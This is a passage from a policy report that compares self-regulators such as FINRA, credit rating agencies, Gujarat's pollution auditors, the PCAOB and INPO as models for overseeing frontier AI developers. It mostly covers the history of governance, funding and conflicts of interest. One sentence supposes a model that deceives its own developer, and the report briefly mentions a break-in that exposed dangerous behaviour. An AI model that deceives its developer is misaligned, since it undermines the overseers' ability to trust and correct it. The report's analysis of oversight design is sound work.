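The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges police their own members, with the SEC able to step in if they failed to. It did not cover most of the over-the-counter market, where dealers traded directly with one another and no exchange set the rules. In 1938 the Maloney Act allowed dealers there to form associations that would register with the SEC and discipline their members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, registered the following year.

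Self-regulation then failed at the exchanges. They had long fixed brokers' commissions, which protected members from price competition at investors' expense. In the late 1960s a surge in trading overwhelmed brokers' record-keeping, and many firms collapsed. In 1975 Congress required SEC approval for a much wider range of SRO rules and let the SEC rewrite them. Fixed commissions ended the same year.

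The worst scandal at NASD itself came in the 1990s, when it both owned and regulated Nasdaq. Dealers there quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found that dealers in 70 of them hardly ever used odd eighths, such as $20⅛, so the gap between the buying and selling prices almost never fell below a quarter of a dollar. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes lost $250 to a quarter-dollar gap, compared with $125 to a gap of an eighth. Soon after newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several leading stocks started to quote odd eighths.

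The SEC concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to oversee the market and that dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work. The SEC's order imposed 14 requirements, including substantial public representation in NASD's governance, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). NASD also moved regulation into a separate subsidiary, and it sold Nasdaq in the following decade.

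FINRA was formed in 2007, when NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms. The merger was a response to duplication more than to a scandal. Nearly 200 large brokerages belonged to both NASD and the exchange, so they answered to two rulebooks and two sets of examiners. Small firms lost influence, because members now voted for industry governors within size classes rather than all together with one vote per firm.

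In December 2008 Bernard Madoff confessed to paying old customers with new customers' money. Investors had lost more than $17 billion of the money they put in. NASD and then FINRA had examined Madoff's brokerage for years without finding the fraud. A review that FINRA commissioned concluded that FINRA's authority did not cover Madoff's investment-advice business, but also that its examiners had not pursued some warning signs. FINRA then created an office for whistleblowers and another for detecting fraud, but Congress did not extend its authority to cover investment advice.

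This case counts against the SEC as well as self-regulation. The SEC did have authority over the advice business, received six substantial complaints over 16 years and never investigated them competently, as its own inspector general found.

On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked to undo part of the 1996 reforms. Under its proposal, the board would shrink, and industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. If the two groups held 12 seats, for example, seven would go to the industry and five to the public. The industry could also hold majorities on several committees, including the nominating committee, but the audit committee would keep its public majority. According to Bureaucracy Times, FINRA argues that the sale of Nasdaq removed the conflict behind the 1996 order and that professional staff decide enforcement matters without the members.

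FINRA is right that owning a market was the most obvious conflict of interest. But the SEC's complaint was that regulated firms had too much influence over their regulator, and those firms still pay its fees. Control of the nominating committee may matter more than the extra seats, because the committee proposes the public governors. If the SEC approves the changes, FINRA will no longer have the independent majority that Hassabis and Thomas want for an AI standards body.

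### What misconduct records show

FINRA's public database, BrokerCheck, lists each broker's jobs, customer disputes and penalties. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used it in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) to follow every registered adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. They counted events such as settled customer complaints, regulatory penalties and dismissals after allegations.

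About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and roughly a third of those had more than one. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found work elsewhere in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed relatively many offenders.

Brokers can also ask arbitrators to erase a customer's complaint, which FINRA describes as an extraordinary remedy. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob studied more than 6,000 requests in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021) and found that brokers who had succeeded in erasing a complaint were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. One reason is that many customers had already settled and had no motive to attend, so arbitrators heard only the broker's side. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023, and many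 requests now go to three specially trained arbitrators, who must all agree.

These figures can't show whether FINRA is better or worse than a government agency would be, since there is no similar group of American brokers without FINRA to compare with. A stricter regulator would also record more misconduct, because it would catch more. The repeat offences are more informative, because FINRA already knew about the first offence and the broker was still selling investments when he or she committed the second. That doesn't mean FINRA should have barred everyone with a settled complaint, as some of those complaints were minor or unfounded. The erased complaints reflect worse on FINRA, because its own arbitration system removed information that would have helped investors predict trouble.

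FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. Kahn reports that SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that deserved the label, using public data on customer complaints, regulatory penalties and ties to brokers from expelled firms. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it is not neutral, and FINRA may have had private information in some firms' favour, but it is still suspicious that FINRA labelled no firms at all.

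Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply properly. As a hypothetical example, if good supervision costs a firm $8 million a year and poor supervision leads to a $10 million fine every four years, the firm saves $5.5 million a year by paying the fines. A frontier developer would face the same calculation, with far larger compliance costs and fines.

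### Does federal control keep growing?

The Cato Institute instead concludes from this history that the private body survived but the government increasingly decided what it did. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, wanted exchanges to take the lead while the government held its power in reserve, like a shotgun "behind the door". After 1975 the SEC approved more rules, reviewed more penalties and applied informal pressure.

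Cato accepts that some of this was justified, since expulsion from FINRA can end a firm's business and the private nondelegation doctrine requires real government control over such a power. An AI body that could block a release worth billions of dollars would face the same demand for supervision, which would slow it down somewhat.

In November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a huge database of trading records that 29 exchanges and associations now run jointly at the industry's expense. The SEC would own the system and Congress would fund it, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). This fits Cato's account well, although the SEC had ordered the industry to build the database. FINRA's request for an industry majority, made the same month, would instead move control back toward the firms. Federal control has clearly grown since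 1934, but it can also shrink, depending on who runs the SEC.

Cato's remedy is to divide the testing among specialised private bodies, each covering one kind of danger. One for cybersecurity would answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models are covered and set a minimum standard for all the evaluators. A federal agency would either make any decision to punish a company or stop a release itself, or promptly review the decision before it took effect.

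This would put expert supervisors closer to each subject, and private evaluators could update their tests quickly. But government would still make the slowest and most contested decisions, so the design would prevent a gradual growth of federal control mainly by accepting that control from the start. Some dangers also don't fit clearly into one category. For example, a model that deceives its own developer is neither a biological problem nor simply a cybersecurity one. Cato itself warns that companies might look for the most lenient body, and a company could do that by arguing that its model belongs in that body's category.

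### Can self-regulation replace public oversight?

Unlike Cato, critics at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, fear too little government involvement rather than too much. Steele gives SROs a narrow role and warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. His colleague Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, objects that AI companies are warning about their own technology while asking for more freedom to regulate themselves. She wants democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society.

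FINRA's history gives this argument considerable support. Two academics exposed the odd-eighths scandal and Madoff's fraud ended with a confession, although in both cases the self-regulator had had access to the firms for years. FINRA's remit is also narrow. A broker can follow every sales rule while the bank that owns the brokerage borrows recklessly, and in 2008 that kind of risk did far more damage than misconduct by brokers. The companies' plans for AI have a similarly narrow remit.

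Thomas replies that a century of scandals is an advantage, because each one produced a reform, such as public board seats or a whistleblower office, that a new body could adopt from the start. He would add protections that FINRA still lacks, such as clearer limits on how the body spends the fines it collects. He notes that the SEC has repeatedly compared self-regulation with the alternatives and concluded that its expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the risk of capture. But the SEC has an interest in that conclusion. FINRA's budget is almost as large as the SEC's, and without FINRA the SEC would have to ask Congress for the money to do the same work.

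The reforms are real, and Thomas is right that an untested design would have none of them. But most came after investors had lost money, and the request to reverse the public majority shows that they can weaken 30 years after a scandal. Congress should therefore write an AI body's most important safeguards into the statute, so that neither the body nor its supervisor could remove them alone.

### More than 3,000 brokers, about a dozen AI companies

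FINRA can expel a small brokerage without much effect on anyone but its customers and staff, who can move to another firm. Suspending one of the dozen or so members of an AI body could interrupt a service used by hundreds of millions of people, as well as hospitals, banks and government offices. Both the body and the company would know this, which could make the threat of suspension less credible. Critics already accuse FINRA of going easy on its largest members, and nearly every member of an AI body would be that large.

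The small number of frontier AI developers also makes neutral judges hard to find. FINRA can fill a hearing panel with industry members who have no connection to the accused firm. On a panel about OpenAI, anyone from another frontier developer would be judging a direct rival, and perhaps a future employer. An AI body would do better to use outside panellists from the start and call company engineers only as witnesses.

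A frontier AI standards body would also have less information to learn from. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so it can spot a brokerage that has five times as many complaints as others of its size. A dozen AI companies with very different products don't provide a reliable average, and a handful of cases a year would build up precedents slowly.

A small membership also has advantages. FINRA's operating expenses come to about $380,000 per member firm. An AI body with 12 members and a budget of $300 million, the figure in the earlier illustration, would have $25 million per member and could keep a permanent team at every company. Thomas adds that the supervisor would have fewer rule changes to follow, and that a fraudster like Madoff could not hide among a dozen AI companies as he could among thousands of brokers. The last point is doubtful. Madoff was one of the best-known people in the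 business and a former chairman of Nasdaq, and regulators had received detailed warnings. His prominence may have protected him better than obscurity would have, and the same could apply to frontier developers, which are all prominent.

The kind of rule also differs, since FINRA mostly judges conduct. Documents and time stamps can usually settle whether a broker told a customer about a fee or traded ahead of the customer's order. It is much harder to establish whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The answer can change with the wording of the questions, the tools the model has and the time the testers spend, so two competent teams may disagree. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' preference for certifying a company's process first. A FINRA-style body could begin by checking whether the company ran the tests it promised, kept the records and reported incidents.

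Brokerage and frontier AI differ most in the harm that a failure can cause. When a brokerage collapses, an industry-funded scheme replaces missing cash and securities up to $500,000 per customer. Investors can still lose heavily, as Madoff's did, but the losses are limited, and FINRA has been able to improve by fixing the causes of its failures. If frontier AI caused a catastrophe of the kind its own developers warn about, it could be too late to learn from the first failure.

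FINRA finds many of its cases through customer complaints and trading records. Neither has a close equivalent when a dangerous model has not yet hurt anyone, so an AI body would have to learn from near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face in July was one, since it exposed dangerous behaviour without causing a disaster.

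## Credit ratings and company audits: what changes when the payer changes

We can't tell from FINRA's history how industry money affects a regulator's judgment, because the same regulator has never been funded another way. Credit ratings and pollution audits come much closer to providing that comparison. In 1974 a rating agency changed who paid it and kept rating the same kind of bonds. In 2009 researchers began a randomised trial in India of a new way to hire, pay and check factories' auditors.

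### Issuer-pays and the 2008 crisis

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, on a scale from AAA down to "junk". Under the issuer-pays model, a bond's issuer chooses and pays the rating agency, and can take its next bond to a competitor. A good rating is worth a lot of money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American rules tied banks' capital requirements to the ratings of their investments, and some pension funds could not buy junk bonds.

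In the years before 2008, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold securities that paid out as the borrowers repaid. Holders of the top layer were paid first, so credit rating agencies rated that layer AAA, a grade with historical expected losses below 0.05%. Levin (2010) presented a Senate investigation's findings about these ratings in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*. By April 2010, the agencies had cut to junk 93% of the 2006 AAA securities backed by subprime loans, which went to borrowers with weak credit, and 91% of those from 2007. The three largest agencies had increased their yearly revenue from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating complex securities.

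Emails that the investigators collected show bankers discussing fees and ratings together. A Merrill Lynch banker accepted a revised Moody's fee on the assumption that the agency would look for "some middle ground" on the ratings. Moody's replied that its analysis was independent of its fees. An analyst at Standard & Poor's (S&P) complained that a new rating model was late because staff had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share".

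The issuer-pays model explains only part of the failure. The agencies also had little data on the new kinds of risky mortgage, allowed too little for fraud by lenders and were short of staff. Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* lists the wider causes that the official inquiry's majority identified, including weak supervision, poor risk management at large financial firms and excessive borrowing. Four of the ten commissioners dissented.

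But the wish to keep clients also made the agencies slower to correct honest mistakes. In July 2006 S&P adopted a stricter model, which called for a 40% larger cushion against losses on one grade of subprime security, but chose not to apply it to securities it had already rated. Levin argues that S&P held back because retesting would probably have led to downgrades and angered issuers. According to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*, the Senate investigators found that both agencies knew in 2006 how many risky loans were going bad, yet kept issuing good ratings for another six months. A body that tests AI models would face the same temptation not to retest whenever it improved a test, because models that had passed the old version would already be on sale.

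Issuers kept paying for ratings after the crisis. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that a bank could no longer wait to see the rating before paying anything. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign agencies to complex securities. The final law required only a study of the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

### What happened when S&P began to charge issuers

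Moody's switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used the gap between these dates to estimate how the change of payer affected ratings. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. A recession or a general fall in bond quality would affect both agencies' ratings, so a change in the difference between them points to something that happened only at S&P.

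Suppose each rating category counts as one point, and Moody's average rose from 6.2 to 6.3 while S&P's rose from 6.0 to 6.3. Of S&P's 0.3-point increase, 0.1 would be the general trend and 0.2 would be specific to S&P. The actual increase specific to S&P was about 0.2 points, equivalent to moving one bond in five up by a whole category. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers, and the difference disappeared after S&P began charging them too.

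S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating. The average increase cut the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year at the time.

This is good evidence that payment affects judgment, but it concerns only one agency's switch, half a century ago. S&P chose when to switch and may have changed other things at the same time. Better information may also explain the result. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* argues that an agency under contract to the issuer should get more private information. But better information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, and it's not obvious why it would favour the bonds that earned the agency the highest fees.

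Investors who pay for ratings also have interests, so a rise in ratings doesn't prove that the new ones were wrong. An investor who already owns a bond gains from a high rating, and one who has bet against the company gains from a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that these interests bias ratings, and that the bias is smaller when the rated company has sophisticated investors who scrutinise the ratings.

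Comparisons between agencies don't clearly favor either payment model. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found S&P, which issuers pay, stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. The agencies differ in more than who pays them, so the 1974 switch is better evidence of how the payer affects ratings. Still, the comparison is a warning that changing the payer won't fix an evaluator's carelessness.

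### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting factories have had to send its pollution regulator a yearly audit, and under the original system each factory chose and paid its auditor. The system had safeguards on paper: audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no audit firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its licence.

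Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples properly would have cost roughly 40,000 for a textile plant. Auditors were evidently selling reports without doing all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and kept the rest under the old rules.

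| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Payment | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central pool |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Unannounced back-checks of 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus scheme in the second year |

For a back-check, engineers from an independent college visited the plant, typically within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The bonus scheme then ranked auditors by how far their readings were from the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

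Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust and soot from boiler chimneys, while the engineers who did the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the law.

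The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. So the improvement came from changing auditors' incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants then polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the fall at 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties, since honest reports made plants cleaner mainly where a serious penalty was likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over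 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit.

### How much was due to the payment?

Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from changing the payer, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected some to fail alone. If only the fee went up, an auditor could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If a central pool paid but plants still chose their auditors, they would still look for lenient ones. If back-checks were added without random assignment, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

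Two comparisons suggest that checks and rewards produced some of the improvement that might otherwise be credited to the central pool. When bonuses began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose sharply at plants under the new rules but not at the others. Auditors working under the old system also seem to have become more accurate after a surprise back-check at one of their clients. Neither comparison was randomized, so other causes are possible.

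The researchers raised the money for the trial's audit pool themselves and the plants paid nothing for those audits, so the trial did not test an industry levy. Plants began paying only in 2015, when Gujarat adopted a permanent version in which they pay a fixed price and software assigns the auditor.

3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that four years later the regulator still had not introduced on-site back-checks. 3ie supported the trial. Gujarat's permanent system combines industry money with random assignment but lacks the back-checks that helped the other parts work, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to it.

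### The levy that followed Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other work for it. At the time, the American audit profession regulated itself. Large firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. The profession also funded its own oversight board. When the board planned special reviews of whether audit firms were obeying independence rules, the profession's association announced in 2000 that it would not pay for them.

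Congress removed that option in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit that inspects and punishes audit firms. The SEC appoints the board's five members, and a compulsory "accounting support fee" on public companies pays for most of its work. The same kind of fee pays for the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules and had previously relied partly on donations from companies and audit firms.

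The SEC approves the oversight board's budget each year, and the board charges companies in proportion to their stock market value, exempting the smallest. If the levy came to $300 million, a company with 0.1% of the total value would pay $300,000. While a company's fee is overdue, its auditor generally may not give it the clean opinion that investors expect. Fines fund scholarships for accounting students, so the board has even less to gain from a fine than FINRA has.

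The board inspects auditors, but the auditors' clients fund it. The closest equivalent for AI would be a charge on AI companies' customers, or on computing power, as Thomas suggests. Funding the evaluation of frontier developers through a levy on those same developers would create a more direct conflict of interest.

Sarbanes-Oxley also left companies paying their own auditors, but it requires a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor and bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* concludes that this ban seems to be working, but that rating agencies' income from other services still creates conflicts. An AI evaluator could have the same problem if a developer gave it consulting work or free computing, even if the developer did not pay for the tests.

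The oversight board has issued harsh findings even though industry is required to fund it. In its 2023 inspections, it found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits it reviewed. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so this figure overstates how common such deficiencies are across all audits, but the profession's own reviews had never found a rate close to it.

FASB also became better at resisting pressure from companies. In 1994 it dropped a plan to make companies count stock options as an expense, after fierce protests from business and an 88–9 Senate vote against it. Ten years later, with the levy in place, it adopted the rule even though the House had voted to block it. The Enron scandal had changed the politics by then, so the levy explains only part of the difference. In 2009 FASB still gave in to pressure from Congress and, within weeks, loosened its rules on valuing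 banks' assets.

### How KPMG got the inspection lists

KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had been doing badly in the oversight board's inspections. In 2014 inspectors found serious faults in more than half of the KPMG audits they examined. The firm began hiring from the board in 2015. One recruit brought a confidential list of the audits the board planned to inspect. Another passed on information before joining KPMG, and an employee who stayed at the board but hoped for a job at KPMG leaked newer lists.

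KPMG staff used the lists to recheck the chosen audits before the inspectors saw them. In early 2017 someone at KPMG raised the alarm, and the firm reported the scheme and dismissed those responsible. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the scheme and over cheating in its internal exams.

No change to the levy would have prevented the leak, because KPMG's influence came from the jobs it could offer. An AI standards body would be more exposed to this risk, because its staff would have few possible employers at the frontier and a leak would spoil its secret tests.

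A waiting period before staff may join a developer would help, and so would a record of who opens each test file. The body could also draw its questions at random just before the test. If it drew 200 from a pool of 2,000, someone who had leaked 200 questions from the pool would on average have revealed only 20 of those in the test.

### The oversight board in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the oversight board and give its work to the SEC, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure did not belong in a budget bill, and Congress dropped it. That July the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the board's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she did. In January 2026 the SEC appointed three new members and a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent most of his career at EY, another of the four largest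 audit firms. The SEC also approved a 2026 budget of $362 million for the board, about 9% less than the year before.

The board survived, and companies still had to pay for it. But the SEC could reduce those payments and replace the board's leaders. It had also changed the leadership in 2017 and 2021, each time after the White House passed to the other party.

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president has had indirect control of the board, because he can dismiss the SEC commissioners who choose it. *For Crucial Federal Agencies, the Veneer of Independence is Stripped Away* (Bramwell, 2026) describes an "identity crisis" at agencies long known for nonpartisan stability. Techdirt points out that the Supreme Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, protecting its governors in a separate ruling on the same day. It would be unwise to count on a similar exception for an AI regulator.

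### Gadinis's case for a standard and auditors

Gadinis would do without a federal supervisor because of this kind of political control. He starts from what companies have already built, such as safety frameworks and outside tests before release. Microsoft has internally reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019, and in one case it refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. Gadinis argues that the EU's AI Act largely copied such arrangements.

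The companies can't supply an outsider to check that they followed their own procedures. Gadinis points to OpenAI's non-profit board, which was supposed to restrain the chief executive and fell apart when it tried. The proposed standards board and its corps of auditors would provide that outside check. Germer (2026) similarly argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight comes too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

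This plan suits AI testing today, where procedures are easier to judge than results. But accounting is a weaker model for independence than Gadinis suggests, because since 2009 a group of securities regulators and other public authorities has been able to veto who sits on the international accounting board.

That board's reform also left concerns about its funding unresolved. In 2001, while the board's new foundation was raising funds, Enron considered donating $500,000 over five years, and Enron's auditor asked in an email whether such gifts would bring access to the people in charge. The foundation still gets part of its income from voluntary contributions, some of them from large audit firms. In September 2025 Atkins warned that the United States might reconsider how readily it accepts accounts under the international rules if the board lacked stable funding, which suggests that governments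 can still put pressure on a private standards board.

The larger problem is that under the accounting model, each developer could hire its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. This overlooks the British and American government testers, but it fairly describes the auditors promised under the September accord. A standard written by an independent board would give those auditors firm criteria to check against, but it would not stop a developer from dropping an auditor who was too thorough, a problem that random assignment solved in Gujarat.

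### From thousands of payers to five

Nguyen and colleagues call the issuer-pays model the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators, and conclude that no industry money should go into writing standards. The evidence supports the analogy better than the conclusion. S&P's ratings rose when issuers became able to take their business elsewhere, but the accounting bodies have been funded by compulsory industry payments for more than 20 years and have still angered the industry. Control over the payment seems to matter more than its source. However, thousands of companies share the accounting levy, and no one has tried one with five payers who are themselves under examination.

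A company that pays $300,000 a year towards an accounting levy has little reason to campaign against it. In the earlier illustration, each of five frontier developers would pay $60 million. They could not withhold the money, but they would have a strong reason to lobby together for a lower rate, and five companies could easily agree on what to ask for. A minimum rate in the law, like the one Thomas proposes for the compute levy, would at least make that dispute public.

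Having few payers is even worse when a company can withdraw its fees. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. An evaluator with only five possible clients would always have a lot of business at stake.

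Random assignment would still help, but it would need adapting. Gujarat had several dozen audit firms, but an AI body might have only four qualified evaluators, so each would soon be assigned to the same developers again. Evaluators also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is costly. For AI, a fixed term of perhaps three years would make sense, if the developer could not end it early or renew it.

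Back-checks would only partly work for AI evaluations. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and expect a similar reading. A second team of AI evaluators could repeat a test on the same version of a model, with the same tools and safeguards, and would catch an evaluator who had skipped the test or invented the result. But repeating the test could not show whether it measured the danger, so a bonus for matching the second team's score might lead evaluators to avoid difficult or unusual tests.

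The regulator's penalties are harder to replace than the auditors. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, and the worst polluters reduced their pollution because they knew this. SAFA, as the companies have described it so far, has no known power to stop a release. Even a perfectly honest evaluator might change little if the developer could release a model despite a bad report.

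## INPO: peer inspection of nuclear power plants

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though INPO can't fine a utility or close a reactor. The utilities pay for it, their chief executives make up its board, and no law created it. That makes it the closest precedent for SAFA, the voluntary body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. But INPO works alongside an insurer and a government regulator that can do a utility far more harm than it can.

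### Why the utilities founded INPO

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power but wants to end INPO's monopoly, notes that much the same fault had occurred 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The shift supervisor there recognised the problem and saved the reactor, but the rest of the industry did not learn from the incident.

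President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded INPO.

The main scholarly account of what followed the Three Mile Island accident is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which describes a surprising success for self-regulation that grew out of the utilities' dependence on one another. Officials told Rees that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Afterwards, the utilities united against what Rees calls "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill drew on the book in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), when it studied INPO as a model for offshore drilling.

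After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered other reactors of the same make to shut down for changes and issued no new operating licences for months. Utilities that had done nothing wrong lost money as a result.

A simple calculation shows why a careful utility would want to inspect a careless one. Suppose an accident at any plant would close the plants of all 26 utilities that ran reactors in 2010. If 25 of them each have a 0.1% chance of an accident in a given year and the last has a 2% chance, every utility has about a 4.5% chance of being shut down that year. A careful utility that halves its own chance of an accident lowers that figure by 0.05 percentage points. If it instead helps the worst operator reduce its chance to 0.1%, the figure falls by 1.9 points, 38 times as much.

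Devanney instead traces INPO to the Price-Anderson Act, under which all reactor owners contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers. He calls this arrangement a "suicide pact". But in 1979 an owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor, so the utilities probably had more to fear from the public and the NRC. The maximum is now about $158 million.

### One inspection cycle

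In 2010, when the spill commission studied it, INPO inspected each of 66 plant sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection.

The team spent two weeks analysing data from the plant and two weeks on site, where it examined operations, maintenance and engineering and watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it wanted plants to aim higher than bare compliance. Writing the report took another week, and reviewing it with INPO's president took perhaps one more. The plant then had to explain how it would address each problem. If the plant was performing badly, INPO followed up more closely and arranged help from other plants.

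Engineers on loan know from their own work where problems tend to go unnoticed, and they take good ideas back to their own plants. But an engineer who criticises a plant harshly may face inspectors from that plant the next year, which is a reason to be lenient. INPO's permanent staff and the shared fear of an accident should limit that temptation.

INPO rated each plant from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of plants got a 1, slightly more got a 2, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. Every November, INPO's president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and showed them every plant's rating. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and others might offer to lend experienced staff. At dinner, with other guests present, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

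Executives took INPO seriously. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," the chairman of one large utility said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*. The chairman also admitted knowing much more about the company's nuclear plant than about its coal plants.

The ratings also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the industry owns, covers damage to a plant and the cost of lost power. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, NEIL charged better-rated plants less, and its staff could read the ratings at INPO's offices but not take copies. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight. None had tried, and NEIL's board would quickly have discussed ending that utility's cover. Utilities therefore have little practical choice about membership,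 though the law does not require it.

INPO now monitors every plant continuously instead of relying on a visit every two years, as its chief executive, Robert Willard, described in NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), a conference session transcript. *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that INPO sorts plants into four categories by how much attention they need, and that just under 70% are in the category that needs the least. INPO wants 90% there by 2030. That goal is sensible for the plants but awkward for INPO, which can also meet it by judging them less strictly.

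INPO has about 300 staff and another 60 on loan. Its 2024 income was $118.4 million, 95% of it listed as contributions, according to ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations*, which collects its tax filings. In 2010 each utility paid according to the number of reactors it owned. INPO sets salaries by comparison with the industry's, and Willard's reported pay for 2024 was $7.6 million. Industry funding lets INPO pay more than government salary limits would allow.

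### What secrecy buys and costs

INPO shows its ratings to the utilities but not the public. It shares more with the NRC than with the public, under terms the two first set out in the 1980s. Under the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007), government inspectors could read a plant's INPO report on site, and NRC managers could read reports at INPO's offices in Atlanta. The NRC could also send observers to an inspection. In return, the NRC agreed to keep INPO's documents confidential and to avoid duplicating INPO's work where it could. It would pursue a problem INPO had found only if the problem was serious and the NRC had no reasonable alternative.

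The agreement was not legally binding, and the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2013) replaced it. Formal access also didn't guarantee openness. Willard conceded at the 2026 conference that INPO had not been very transparent with the NRC 13 years earlier, but said it was now much more transparent.

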